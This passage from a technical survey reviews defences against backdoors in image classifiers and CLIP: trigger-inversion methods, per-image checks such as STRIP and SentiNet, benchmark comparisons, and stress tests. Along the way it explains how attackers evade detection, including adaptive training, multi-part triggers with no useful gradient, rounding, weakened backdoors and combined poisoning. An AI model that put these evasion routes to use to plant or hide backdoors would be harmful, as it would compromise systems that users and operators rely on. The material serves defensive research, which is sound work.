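A larger trigger needs a larger mask, which eventually becomes about as large as a clean class's mask. On traffic signs, detection failed when the square trigger covered more than about 19% of the image. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, because small masks were no longer unusual, although every target class still had a smaller mask than any clean class. Even when all 43 classes were targets, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

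Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, found that the search often returned patterns that were not the planted trigger. Some were very large or scattered, and others covered the object in the image. TABOR keeps the premise of a compact patch and makes it stricter, assuming a simple shape or symbol in a corner of the image. It adds four penalties to the search:

- The first penalises large masks.
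- The second penalises scattered masks by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. Four pixels in a solid block score 8, while four isolated pixels score 16.
- The third blanks out the area under the mask and penalises the trigger if the network no longer recognises the object.
- The fourth shows the network the trigger without the rest of the image and penalises it if the answer is not the target class.

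TABOR then replaces mask size in the anomaly index with a score that combines these properties. For a white square in the corner of a traffic sign, the F1 score for overlap between the reconstructed and real masks rose from 0.58 with Neural Cleanse to 0.97 with TABOR. For a logo on ImageNet pictures, F1 never exceeded 0.42.

Guo and colleagues also reported that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, while TABOR almost always found it. A later comparison did not reproduce this advantage. It tested CIFAR-10 networks, half of them clean and half backdoored with a patch trigger, and Neural Cleanse was correct 95% of the time and TABOR 92.5%.

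### Triggers that change the whole image

A colour filter or slight warping changes pixels across the image, by amounts that depend on the picture. No single mask and pattern can reproduce this. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore moved part of the search to the activations of the last convolutional layer. They found that the neurons most responsible for a backdoor have similar activations in most images with the trigger, whatever else the images show. These images therefore lie close to the set of activations a for which

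m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t

Here the mask m selects activations instead of pixels, and t holds their usual values when the trigger is present. Suppose m selects the second and third of four activations, and t holds the values 7 and 5. Then (1, 7, 5, 0) and (4, 7, 5, 2) both meet the condition.

Their method, FeatureRE, trains a small network to alter whole images while searching for m. The altered images must resemble the originals, the selected activations must vary little from one altered image to another, and m may select only about 5% of all activations. The method then inserts the values t into the activations of clean images, and reports a backdoor if the classifier then assigns more than 80% of those images to the suspected class.

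With ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10, FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of networks as clean or backdoored in the test with patches, and 93% in the tests with filters and warping. Reversing the sign of the selected activations lowered the average success rate of filter, warping and image-dependent triggers from 96.8% to 0.3%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When the attacker knew the method and trained the network to evade it, detection accuracy fell to 65%.

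A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the formula from Neural Cleanse:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ translates an image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ translates it back. A filter that affects every pixel may be a small, fixed change in the right representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as before. UNICORN trains two networks to approximate φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for the mask and pattern. The table shows how often each method correctly classified CIFAR-10 networks as clean or backdoored. Each trigger was tested on 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks, so 50% is no better than guessing.

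| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| TABOR | 92.5% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| UNICORN | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. A wider search can also find more patterns that fool a clean network, so these methods depend on their other constraints to exclude them. Letting FeatureRE alter the images more raised its false alarms from 1 in 20 clean networks to 3 in 20.

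### Recent methods

*Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents BTI-DBF, a method that starts by separating the features of the clean content from the rest, then trains a generator to produce triggers from the remaining features.

It is hard to name a best method for 2025 or 2026, because the new ones have mostly been tested in different settings. One of the more general is that of Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*. They show that on face recognition networks, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger, since the face also raises the target's score. Their search avoids aiming at any class:

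1. For each clean image, find a pattern that strengthens its correct class, and subtract that pattern from the image.
2. Record which class the network now chooses. If there is a backdoor, the target class should come up unusually often.
3. Train a small clean network on the reference set and compare its responses with those of the suspect network, to exclude the regions that matter for ordinary recognition.
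4. Search for the trigger in the remaining regions, and unlearn it.

The first two steps do not need a separate search for every class, which saves much time when there are many classes. Sun and colleagues report that none of six kinds of attack evaded the method, including attacks whose triggers overlap with the object. However, the second step uses k-means, which also finds two groups in clean networks. For example, a network's classification of a cat may be easier to change to "dog" than to "truck". The researchers repair these natural trojans too, so an alarm does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

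Other recent work extends trigger inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs the trigger using CLIP's internal representation of images, then adjusts the activations that the trigger affects. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can show subjects unrelated to the model's task. It looks for a trigger that can slightly change every pixel, rather than for a patch.

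### When the search fails

Trigger inversion often works well on the triggers it was designed for. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI's image classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, two teams using it had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, but a third had only 0.61 to 0.71. Neural Cleanse also detected most of the backdoors in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025). But Jia, Wyllie and colleagues found in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) that an attacker who controls training can make Neural Cleanse miss a backdoor.

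The search needs useful gradients, meaning that a partly correct trigger must already raise the target's score. This can fail for triggers made of several parts, which Childress and colleagues describe as difficult for trigger inversion. Suppose p and q, each between 0 and 1, measure how much of each part is present, and the backdoor adds

20 × max(0, p + q − 1.5)

to the target's score. The complete trigger adds 10. With half of each part present, the backdoor adds nothing, and a slightly better guess still adds nothing. The gradient from the backdoor is zero, so the search has no reason to move towards the trigger. The fixed operations of an architectural backdoor could have the same effect. So could rounding activations to 8 bits, which may help explain why Neural Cleanse was among the detectors that failed on Pandey and Ye's rounded networks.

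Reconstructing a trigger also requires a consistent target class. An untargeted backdoor has none, so Neural Cleanse may miss it for the same reason as MM-BD. A backdoor whose target depends on the image's true class is easier to find because the defender can search each pair of classes separately, though 43 classes then require 1,806 searches instead of 43. In the tests reported in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, UMD, an extension of Neural Cleanse for such backdoors, found every backdoored pair in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of one design.

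Finally, the trigger must belong to the family that the method searches. Neural Cleanse found only 2 of the 20 colour-filter backdoors in the *UNICORN* comparison. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 for a trigger that covers the whole image and varies between images. BTI-DBF searches among features but has the same limitation. It failed to reconstruct the dense pattern in *Checkerboard* (2026), and the network classified the images BTI-DBF generated almost evenly across all classes. The reconstruction may have failed because the pattern overlaps with the clean content everywhere, so the method cannot separate the two.

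## Checking each image as it arrives

A defender can also check each image when it reaches the model, even without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Published checks look for one of three signals: a prediction that stays the same after changes to the image that should alter it, a small region of the image that determines the prediction by itself, or an unusual pattern of activations inside the network.

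### Blending the image with other images

If someone blends a picture of a stop sign with a picture of another sign, an ordinary classifier usually becomes unsure or changes its answer. A trigger that works on every image should still work on the blend. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this difference into a test:

1. Make N copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different image from a clean reference set.
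2. Run the copies through the model and record the class probabilities.
3. Calculate the average entropy of these probabilities.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

The average entropy is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for copy n. A copy contributes zero if the model is certain of one class. With ten classes, it contributes at most 3.32, when all ten are equally likely.

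The example below uses invented probabilities for three classes and only two copies of each image.

| Incoming image | Probabilities, copy 1 | Probabilities, copy 2 | Entropy of each copy | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.50 and 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Stop sign with trigger | 98%, 1%, 1% | 99%, 1%, 0% | 0.16 and 0.08 | 0.12 |

A threshold of 0.3 would flag only the second image. H measures the model's uncertainty about each copy, not whether the copies get the same label. If the model gave one copy of a clean image 98% for the first class and another copy 98% for the second, H would be only about 0.16, even though the label had changed. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the model uncertain about clean images.

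To set the threshold, the defender calculates H for clean images, fits a bell curve and chooses an acceptable false positive rate. In one CIFAR-10 network, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a false positive rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.28. At that rate, STRIP caught every image with a trigger in the main CIFAR-10 and traffic sign tests. On MNIST, it missed 1.85% of images with a small square trigger and none with a heart-shaped one. It also detected a semi-transparent cartoon trigger that covered the whole image and was too large for some other methods to handle.

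The main tests used 100 copies per image, but ten were enough on traffic signs. With ten copies, checking an image took 6.1 milliseconds, on top of 4.6 for the ordinary prediction. The defender needs the class probabilities but no access to the network's internals.

STRIP has difficulty detecting triggers that work only on images from certain classes, because blending also disturbs the features of the original class. Gao and colleagues found that the entropies of clean images and images with such a trigger overlapped. They also found that an attacker who knew the method could remove the difference in entropy, but clean images then had abnormally high entropy (H above 3). *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) showed that STRIP's signal weakens when a backdoor works on only a small share of the images with the trigger.

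### Scaling the pixels or the network

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image instead of blending it. The method multiplies every pixel by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and limits the results to the maximum brightness. A pixel at 20% of the maximum rises to 60% in the first copy and reaches the maximum in the others. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

SPC = (number of copies with the original label) / (number of copies)

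An image that keeps its label in four of five brightened copies scores 0.8. A high score suggests a trigger, because a network that has overfitted to the trigger still responds to it when it is brighter. In a network without a backdoor, brightening images lowered the network's confidence whether or not they contained the trigger.

The check needs only the predicted label, so a customer of an online classification service can use it. It works without clean images, but with a few from each class it can correct for classes whose images tend to keep their label anyway. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six attacks was 0.93 with or without this correction, compared with 0.76 for STRIP. Most of the improvement came on attacks that warp the image slightly or add a faint trigger that differs from image to image, where STRIP did no better than guessing. The check made prediction only about 5% slower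 when all the copies were processed together.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems caused by the limit on pixel values. Black pixels stay black and white pixels stay white, so a clean high-contrast image may hardly change and may keep its label. Brightening can also turn the area around a white trigger white, so the trigger disappears.

IBD-PSC avoids this by scaling the network, whose parameters have no maximum. Batch normalisation, described earlier as a source of stored means and variances, also applies two trained parameters, γ and β:

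output = γ (a − μ)/σ + β

The method multiplies the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, by 1.5 in the last batch normalisation layer, then in the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a clean reference set. It then makes five scaled networks, each with one more scaled layer than the one before. An image's score is the average probability that these networks give to the label the unscaled network predicted, and the method flags images that score above 0.9.

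If a clean image keeps its label with probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%, its score is 0.36. An image with a trigger might have probabilities between 95% and 99% and a score of 0.97. Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that sufficiently large activations make a backdoored network choose the target class. This is why scaling changes the label of most clean images but not of images with the trigger.

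The comparison used CIFAR-10 and a clean reference set of 100 images. The table gives AUROCs and includes TeCo, a 2023 method that checks whether an image's label is about equally robust to different kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
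| Slight warping | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Faint, different in each image | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

SCALE-UP scored 0.92 on the warping trigger in its original tests, so its performance on this trigger depends on how researchers train and test the network.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the AUROCs indicate. Across eight attacks, SCALE-UP flagged between 19% and 29% of clean images from ordinary classes, and between 54% and 94% of those from the target class. IBD-PSC flagged at most about 10% of clean images from ordinary classes. For the target class, it flagged below 19% in seven of the eight attacks but 69% for warping. If scaling moves images towards the target class, a clean image that already belongs there is less likely to change its label, and so more likely to be flagged. A high AUROC can hide this problem because the target class is only a tenth of the CIFAR-10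 test set.

An attacker who knew about SCALE-UP reduced its AUROC to 0.47, but small amounts of random noise then stopped the backdoor from working on many images. Hou and colleagues report a lowest AUROC of 0.82 for IBD-PSC against attackers who knew about it. Unlike SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC needs the model's parameters.

### Finding the region that decides the prediction

A sticker on a stop sign takes up only a small part of the picture but can determine the answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed a general method for mapping which parts of an image support a class. If A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and y is the logit of the class, the method first calculates a weight for each channel:

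α_k = average over p of ∂y/∂A_k(p)

This is the average effect on the logit of a small increase in the channel's activations. The map is then

M(p) = max(0, Σₖ α_k A_k(p))

Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 at a person's face and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 8 at a sticker and a weight of 3. If each channel is zero elsewhere, the map has a value of 1 at the face and 24 at the sticker.

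Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where channels respond to parts of objects but still keep their positions. If the next layer averages each channel into one pooled feature, it discards the positions, so the pooled features alone cannot provide a map. With this averaging, the channel weight α_k is proportional to the classification layer's weight for that channel's pooled feature.

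Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used Grad-CAM on the feature maps of the final pooling layer, in networks where this layer still keeps a grid of positions. Their method works as follows:

1. Map the predicted class and keep the area where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. In the example above, this keeps the sticker and excludes the face.
2. Classify segments of the image separately to find other classes that may be present, and remove the areas that support those classes.
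3. Paste the remaining region onto clean images and count how many of them the network assigns to the class predicted for the original image.
4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste it onto the clean images and record the network's average confidence.
5. Compare the two results with those for regions taken from clean images, and flag the image if they are unusual.

The noise test is needed because a large harmless region can change the network's answer just by covering the object. Noise of the same size would also lower its confidence. A small trigger changes many answers, but noise in its place has little effect.

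SentiNet detected 99.2% of successful attacks on a face recognition network, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. On the traffic sign detector from *BadNets*, with a flower as the trigger, it detected 85% and raised false alarms on 13% of clean images. Chou and colleagues suggest that this network's smaller pooling grid, 12 by 12 instead of 16 by 16, made the map less precise, so the regions included irrelevant parts of the sign. They estimate a delay of 2.5 seconds per image with efficient code. The method has difficulty with large triggers, because a region large enough to contain one hides most of any image it is placed over.

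*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is designed for systems such as cars, which need an answer even when an image contains a trigger. It applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, before any final pooling, to find the region that most influences the classifier's output, and cuts that region out of the image. A second network repaints the gap, and the classifier labels the repaired image. The repainting network is trained on unlabelled clean images with randomly placed gaps, so it needs no examples of triggers. Without repainting, cutting out regions lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

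Februus treats every image this way, so its effect on clean images matters as much as its effect on triggers.

| Task | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.3% | 90.8% → 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% → 0.0% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% → 0.1% | 97.0% → 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% → 0.0% | 91.9% → 91.8% |

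The process added between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image. When the trigger covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but the network correctly classified just 80.6% of the repaired images because too little of the sign remained. The process was less effective against a trigger that worked only on some people's faces, reducing its success rate from 98% to 15%. Doan and colleagues tested triggers that occupy a limited area. If the trigger were a colour filter or slight warping across the whole image, removing one region would probably leave enough of it to activate the backdoor.

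*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents TRIM, a method for removing trigger regions. TRIM divides an image into regions, queries the model to check which ones act as triggers, and purifies those regions together. It stores the features of regions already checked to speed up later checks. Unlike SentiNet and Februus, it works without clean images or access to the network's internals, so it cannot use Grad-CAM.

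### Unusual activations inside the network

An image with a trigger may also produce an unusual combination of activations, even if each channel's average is normal. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) detects such combinations with Gram matrices. If row i of a matrix F lists the activations of channel i at every position, the Gram matrix is

G = FFᵀ

Beatrix checks each image using the Gram matrix G of its activations. The entry Gᵢⱼ is the product of the activations of channels i and j at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix uses clean images to learn which values are normal for each class, then flags an image whose values differ too much from those of its predicted class.

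Suppose two channels each have two positions. The first channel's activations are (3, 0) on a clean image and (0, 3) on an image with a trigger. The second channel's activations are (0, 3) on both images.

| Image | Product before pooling | Pooled features | Product after average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |
| With trigger | 0 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |

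A Gram matrix from the convolutional layer distinguishes these images, but one from the pooled features does not, so whether the method works can depend on the choice of layer. The defender also needs access to the activations and enough clean images to estimate what is normal for each class. The Gram matrix can't reveal a trigger that produces the same combinations as clean images of the target class.

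TED, a 2023 method by Mo and colleagues, tracks how an image's nearest neighbours change as it passes through the network, rather than examining each layer separately. At each layer, TED ranks clean images by their distance from the new image and records the rank of the closest one in the predicted class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* describes this signal as "topological dynamics" and lists TED among the more recent methods for checking images while a classifier is in use.

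For a clean picture of a dog, the nearest other dog might be the 5th, 3rd, 1st and 1st closest image in four successive layers. For a picture of a cat with a trigger, which the network classifies as a dog, the nearest dog might rank 60th, 48th, 20th and 1st, because the cat's activations start near those of other cats and move close to those of dogs only near the end. TED learns from clean images which sequences of ranks are normal and flags images with unusual ones. Unlike clustering the training images, this doesn't require the final activations of clean and triggered images to remain separate.

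An ordinary mistake can look like a triggered image, because a clean cat image that the network classifies as a dog may also have activations close to those of other cats in the early layers. A trigger that changed the features from the first layer onwards could leave a weaker signal. TED must also store the clean images' activations for each layer and search them for every new image, which takes more memory than checking only the output.

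The checks differ in whether they could observe a change in the pooled features directly.

| Check | What it examines | Pooled features | Additional work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Not examined | 10 to 100 runs of the model |
| SCALE-UP | Predicted labels | Not examined | 5 runs |
| IBD-PSC | Class probabilities after scaling late layers | Changed by the scaling, but not examined | 5 runs |
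| SentiNet | Feature maps of the final pooling layer, then predictions | Examined | At least 200 runs, with 100 clean images |
| Februus | Last convolutional layer | Not examined | Grad-CAM, repainting and another run |
| Beatrix | Combinations of activations | Examined if the defender chooses that layer | Calculation of Gram matrices |
| TED | Activations in several layers | Examined if the defender includes that layer | Search for neighbours in each layer |

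A check that examines only the output can detect a backdoor elsewhere in the network, but only if the output shows the pattern the check is designed to detect. For example, *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that, with one architectural backdoor, SCALE-UP scores were similar for 20 images with and without the trigger.

### Stopping an attack without proving a backdoor

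A defender can stop an attack by rejecting an image that contains a trigger, or by using Februus to remove the trigger, without identifying the attack's cause. But these checks may also flag an image when the model has no backdoor.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on an ImageNet network with no planted backdoor, using an adversarial patch that made the network classify images as toasters. SentiNet detected 98.5% of the successful attacks. The patch met both of the method's conditions because it determined the prediction and still worked when pasted onto other images.

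The defender sets STRIP's alarm threshold using clean images run through the same model, so a fixed share of clean images will set off alarms whether or not the model has a backdoor. Gao and colleagues consider an alarm strong evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model's predictions should change when an image is blended with others. Many more alarms than expected, mostly for one class, would be better evidence than a single alarm. The defender could then try to reconstruct a trigger for that class or look for a pattern shared by the flagged images.

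A lack of alarms is also weak evidence that the model is clean, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet. Abbasi and colleagues add that some triggers evade these checks because they adapt to each image or survive the changes the defender makes.

Guo et al. and Hou et al. both point out that their methods filter images but do not repair the model. If the owner later runs the model without this filter, the same trigger will work again.

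## How the defences compare in common tests

Most results so far come from papers that present a new defence and test it on networks the same researchers trained, which makes the results hard to compare. MM-BD, for example, did much worse when another team tested it. A common test runs several defences on the same networks against the same attacks, so any difference in results comes from the defences or their settings.

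### Rankings that change with the dataset

*BackdoorBench* (2024) is a public benchmark, created because researchers used such different settings that comparisons between papers could be unfair or wrong. It covers 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using four network designs, four datasets and five shares of poisoned data. Defenders can't tune a defence to an attack they don't know, and Pandey and Ye cite the benchmark's 2022 version as evidence that many defences miss even basic attacks without such tuning.

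A smaller comparison shows how much rankings can change. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tuned defences on CIFAR-10 and then used the same settings on German traffic signs. Of the three defences not yet described, Frequency Analysis flags images by their frequency patterns, Anti-Backdoor Learning flags those the network learns unusually fast, and Cognitive Distillation flags those in which a very small part is enough to produce the same activations as the whole image. The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on traffic signs, applied one at a time.

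| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Signs: attack success | Signs: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 91.9% | 74.4% | 97.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 92.6% | 9.7% | 96.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 66.3% | 92.2% | 59.5% | 97.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 91.1% | 50.9% | 97.2% |
| Frequency Analysis | 9.9% | 33.2% | 61.2% | 97.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.3% | 91.1% | 45.5% | 96.3% |
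| Cognitive Distillation | 50.5% | 91.6% | 69.7% | 97.3% |

Neural Cleanse was easily the best of these defences on traffic signs, but it reduced the attacks' success by less than half on CIFAR-10. Frequency Analysis had the lowest attack success rate on CIFAR-10, but only because it discarded so much training data that the network became nearly useless.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced two of the seven attacks to below 3% and left a blended noise pattern at 100%. It even left a small corner patch, the kind of trigger it was designed for, at 92%, though it reduced the same patch to 0.4% on traffic signs.

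### The TrojAI competition

According to Majurski, Juba and colleagues, TrojAI built reference datasets and ran a competition on networks that the competitors could not see. In the early image rounds, the testers combined street photographs with traffic signs and used coloured polygons as triggers. One network could have up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. The testers also placed triggers on other classes during training and kept the correct labels, so the network couldn't simply learn to recognise the polygon.

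Teams received a public set of networks and submitted programs, which NIST ran without internet access on hidden networks. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 public networks and 200 hidden ones. By September 2022, there were 288 public networks and 432 hidden ones, because the testers wanted detectors that needed fewer examples. They used half the hidden networks for the leaderboard and the other half to check for overfitting, because a team that submitted repeatedly could adjust its program to the leaderboard scores.

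This design protects against thresholds chosen after seeing the answers, but small differences in rank still mean little. With 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so two teams that score 0.88 and 0.93 may be equally good.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as networks grew larger. The main alternative was to train a classifier on statistics of the weights, such as their mean, spread and singular values. This was much faster and worked best on small networks when similar reference networks were available. In a large network, a backdoor can consist of many small changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation.

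K-Arm made trigger inversion faster, reducing search time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. It works on one class at a time, favouring classes whose reconstructed trigger is small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks another class at random. The random choices help because a target class may not stand out at first. In one TrojAI network, the target's reconstructed trigger was larger than those of many clean classes until the fifth round of the search.

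Ex-Ray reduces false alarms from natural trojans. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes a network classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between clean cat and dog images also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that distinguish clean cats from cats with the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably uses the ordinary differences between cats and dogs, and Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm. It improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

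By the end of the programme, the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance was still unsolved. Methods also transferred poorly between fields, and adapting an image detector to text took substantial work.

### Detectors trained on other networks

A defender can also learn the signs of a backdoor from examples, instead of deciding in advance what to look for. MNTD, a method from 2019, does this as follows:

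1. Train many small networks on data similar to the suspect network's, some of them clean and others with randomly chosen backdoors.
2. Send the same query images through each network and record the class probabilities.
3. Train a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from these probabilities, and adjust the query images at the same time to make the difference clearer.
4. Send the final query images through the suspect network and classify its answers.

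MNTD needs only the suspect network's output, and it does not assume a small trigger or a single target class. However, the output depends on the network's architecture as well as on whether it has a backdoor. Suppose that for a certain query, clean networks of one design output a probability of 0.2 and backdoored ones output 0.6. MNTD's classifier might learn a threshold of 0.4. If clean networks of another design output 0.7 and backdoored ones 0.9, the classifier will flag every network of that design, including the clean ones.

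ArcGen, published in December 2025, tries to remove this effect. It passes the network's output through an additional layer, trained so that networks with similar backdoors but different architectures produce similar features. The training compares individual networks and the overall distributions for each architecture. In tests on 16,896 networks, ArcGen improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5%, but those architectures were still ordinary published designs.

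Classifiers trained on weights have the same difficulty. One TrojAI round used object detectors, which find and label several objects in an image, and the networks varied in both architecture and dataset. The weight-statistics method that Reese and colleagues report had an AUROC of 0.75 in that round, compared with 0.93 for the leading trigger-inversion method. The weight-statistics method scored 0.99 in a round on small malware classifiers.

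### Conditions missing from the common tests

All these comparisons use known attacks, and many use small images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so results on them may not carry over to the larger images that many deployed classifiers process. Test results may also overstate a detector's accuracy in use if researchers chose its threshold after seeing which networks had backdoors.

The tests also provide little evidence about backdoors outside the weights. TrojAI excluded architectural backdoors, and Childress and colleagues note that *BackdoorBench* has limited coverage of them. A high rank in either is therefore mainly evidence that a defence works against weight backdoors.

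Three stress tests show what happens when other common conditions change. They too used small datasets and weight backdoors.

### Rounding the weights

In December 2025, Pandey and Ye tested how well five defences work when a network's weights are rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time. They used two *BadNets* networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs.

Neural Cleanse found both backdoors at full precision but neither after rounding to 8 bits. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, STRIP and the silent-neuron rule missed both even at full precision, so the test shows the effect of rounding only on Neural Cleanse. The published protocol may explain some of the four defences' failures, because it gives each defence only the network and clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned training images, and STRIP looks for incoming images with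 a trigger, so these three had nothing to find if they received only clean images.

The table shows Neural Cleanse's masks for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the anomaly index, calculated from the published mask sizes. An index above 2 raises an alarm.

| Precision | Target's mask size | Median mask size | MAD | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 215.6 | 282.1 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 bits | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 | Undefined |
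| 4 bits | 222.9 | 246.1 | 33.9 | 0.5 |

At 8 bits, all classes ended up with the same mask size. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the rounded weights, which create flat regions where the search has little useful gradient. With no gradient from the network, only the penalty on mask size would guide the search, and that penalty is the same for every class.

The 4-bit results support this explanation. The 4-bit networks had rounded weights but still calculated at full precision, so gradients were available. Neural Cleanse again found the backdoor in the traffic sign network, whose clean accuracy was 95.6%. It failed on CIFAR-10, but rounding had also reduced that network's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, so few people would use it.

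Rounding to 8 bits therefore breaks the assumption that the defender can search the network by following gradients. Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before rounding. A defender who receives only the 8-bit network could perhaps copy its weights into a full-precision version and search that, but the study did not test this. Checking before rounding is not always enough, because some backdoors become active only afterwards.

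### Backdoors that seldom work

Many defences look for a trigger that works on nearly every image. In August 2026, Riaz and Yu tested triggers that work on only a few. They weakened backdoors in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs while keeping clean accuracy largely unchanged, then compared clean networks, networks with the original backdoors and networks with the weakened ones.

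Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor all detected the original backdoors but missed the weakened ones. Neural Cleanse missed them because the target class no longer had an unusually small mask. STRIP failed because blending an image with others now disrupted the trigger, so the network became about as uncertain as it was for clean images.

FreeEagle constructs typical internal activations for each class and checks whether they also favour one particular other class. On CIFAR-10, its anomaly score fell from 2.51 to 0.22, below the threshold of 1. DeBackdoor searches for the most effective trigger it can find and scores it with a continuous version of the attack success rate:

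| Dataset | Clean network | Original backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Traffic signs | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened networks still scored slightly higher than the clean ones, but the difference was too small to flag them reliably. The weakened traffic sign network scored only 0.02 when the trigger differed from image to image.

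Even if a backdoor seldom works, an attacker who keeps a copy of the network can look for an image on which it does. Riaz and Yu also measured how easily small changes to an image could produce the target class. This took about two steps for images with the trigger in weakened networks, compared with about 30 for clean images in the baseline test. The two groups of images differ, so the comparison does not show exactly how much of the gap comes from the remaining backdoor.

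Training the network on images with the trigger and their correct labels weakened the backdoor, and Min and colleagues achieved a lasting repair the same way. The weakened networks are therefore partly repaired, and how dangerous they are depends on how much of the backdoor remains.

### Several backdoors at once

A dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues tested this case by combining all the attacks from their comparison in one training set, each with a different target class. They poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic signs. The networks learned all the backdoors fairly well and lost little clean accuracy.

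The attacks also affected one another. A single-pixel trigger worked on only 1% of traffic signs when used alone, but on more than 90% when combined with the other attacks. The researchers suggest that a patch trigger in the same corner had made the network more likely to respond to that area.

With one attack at a time, the six existing defences left an average attack success rate of 48% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on traffic signs. With all attacks together, the averages rose to 64% and 84%. The single-pixel trigger could account for up to about 15 points of the rise on traffic signs, because it hardly worked there on its own. Even Spectral Signatures, the best usable defence on CIFAR-10, left three attacks working almost perfectly.

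Neural Cleanse assumes that most classes are clean, but seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets. This explains its failure on CIFAR-10 better than its failure on the traffic signs, where only six of 43 classes were targets.

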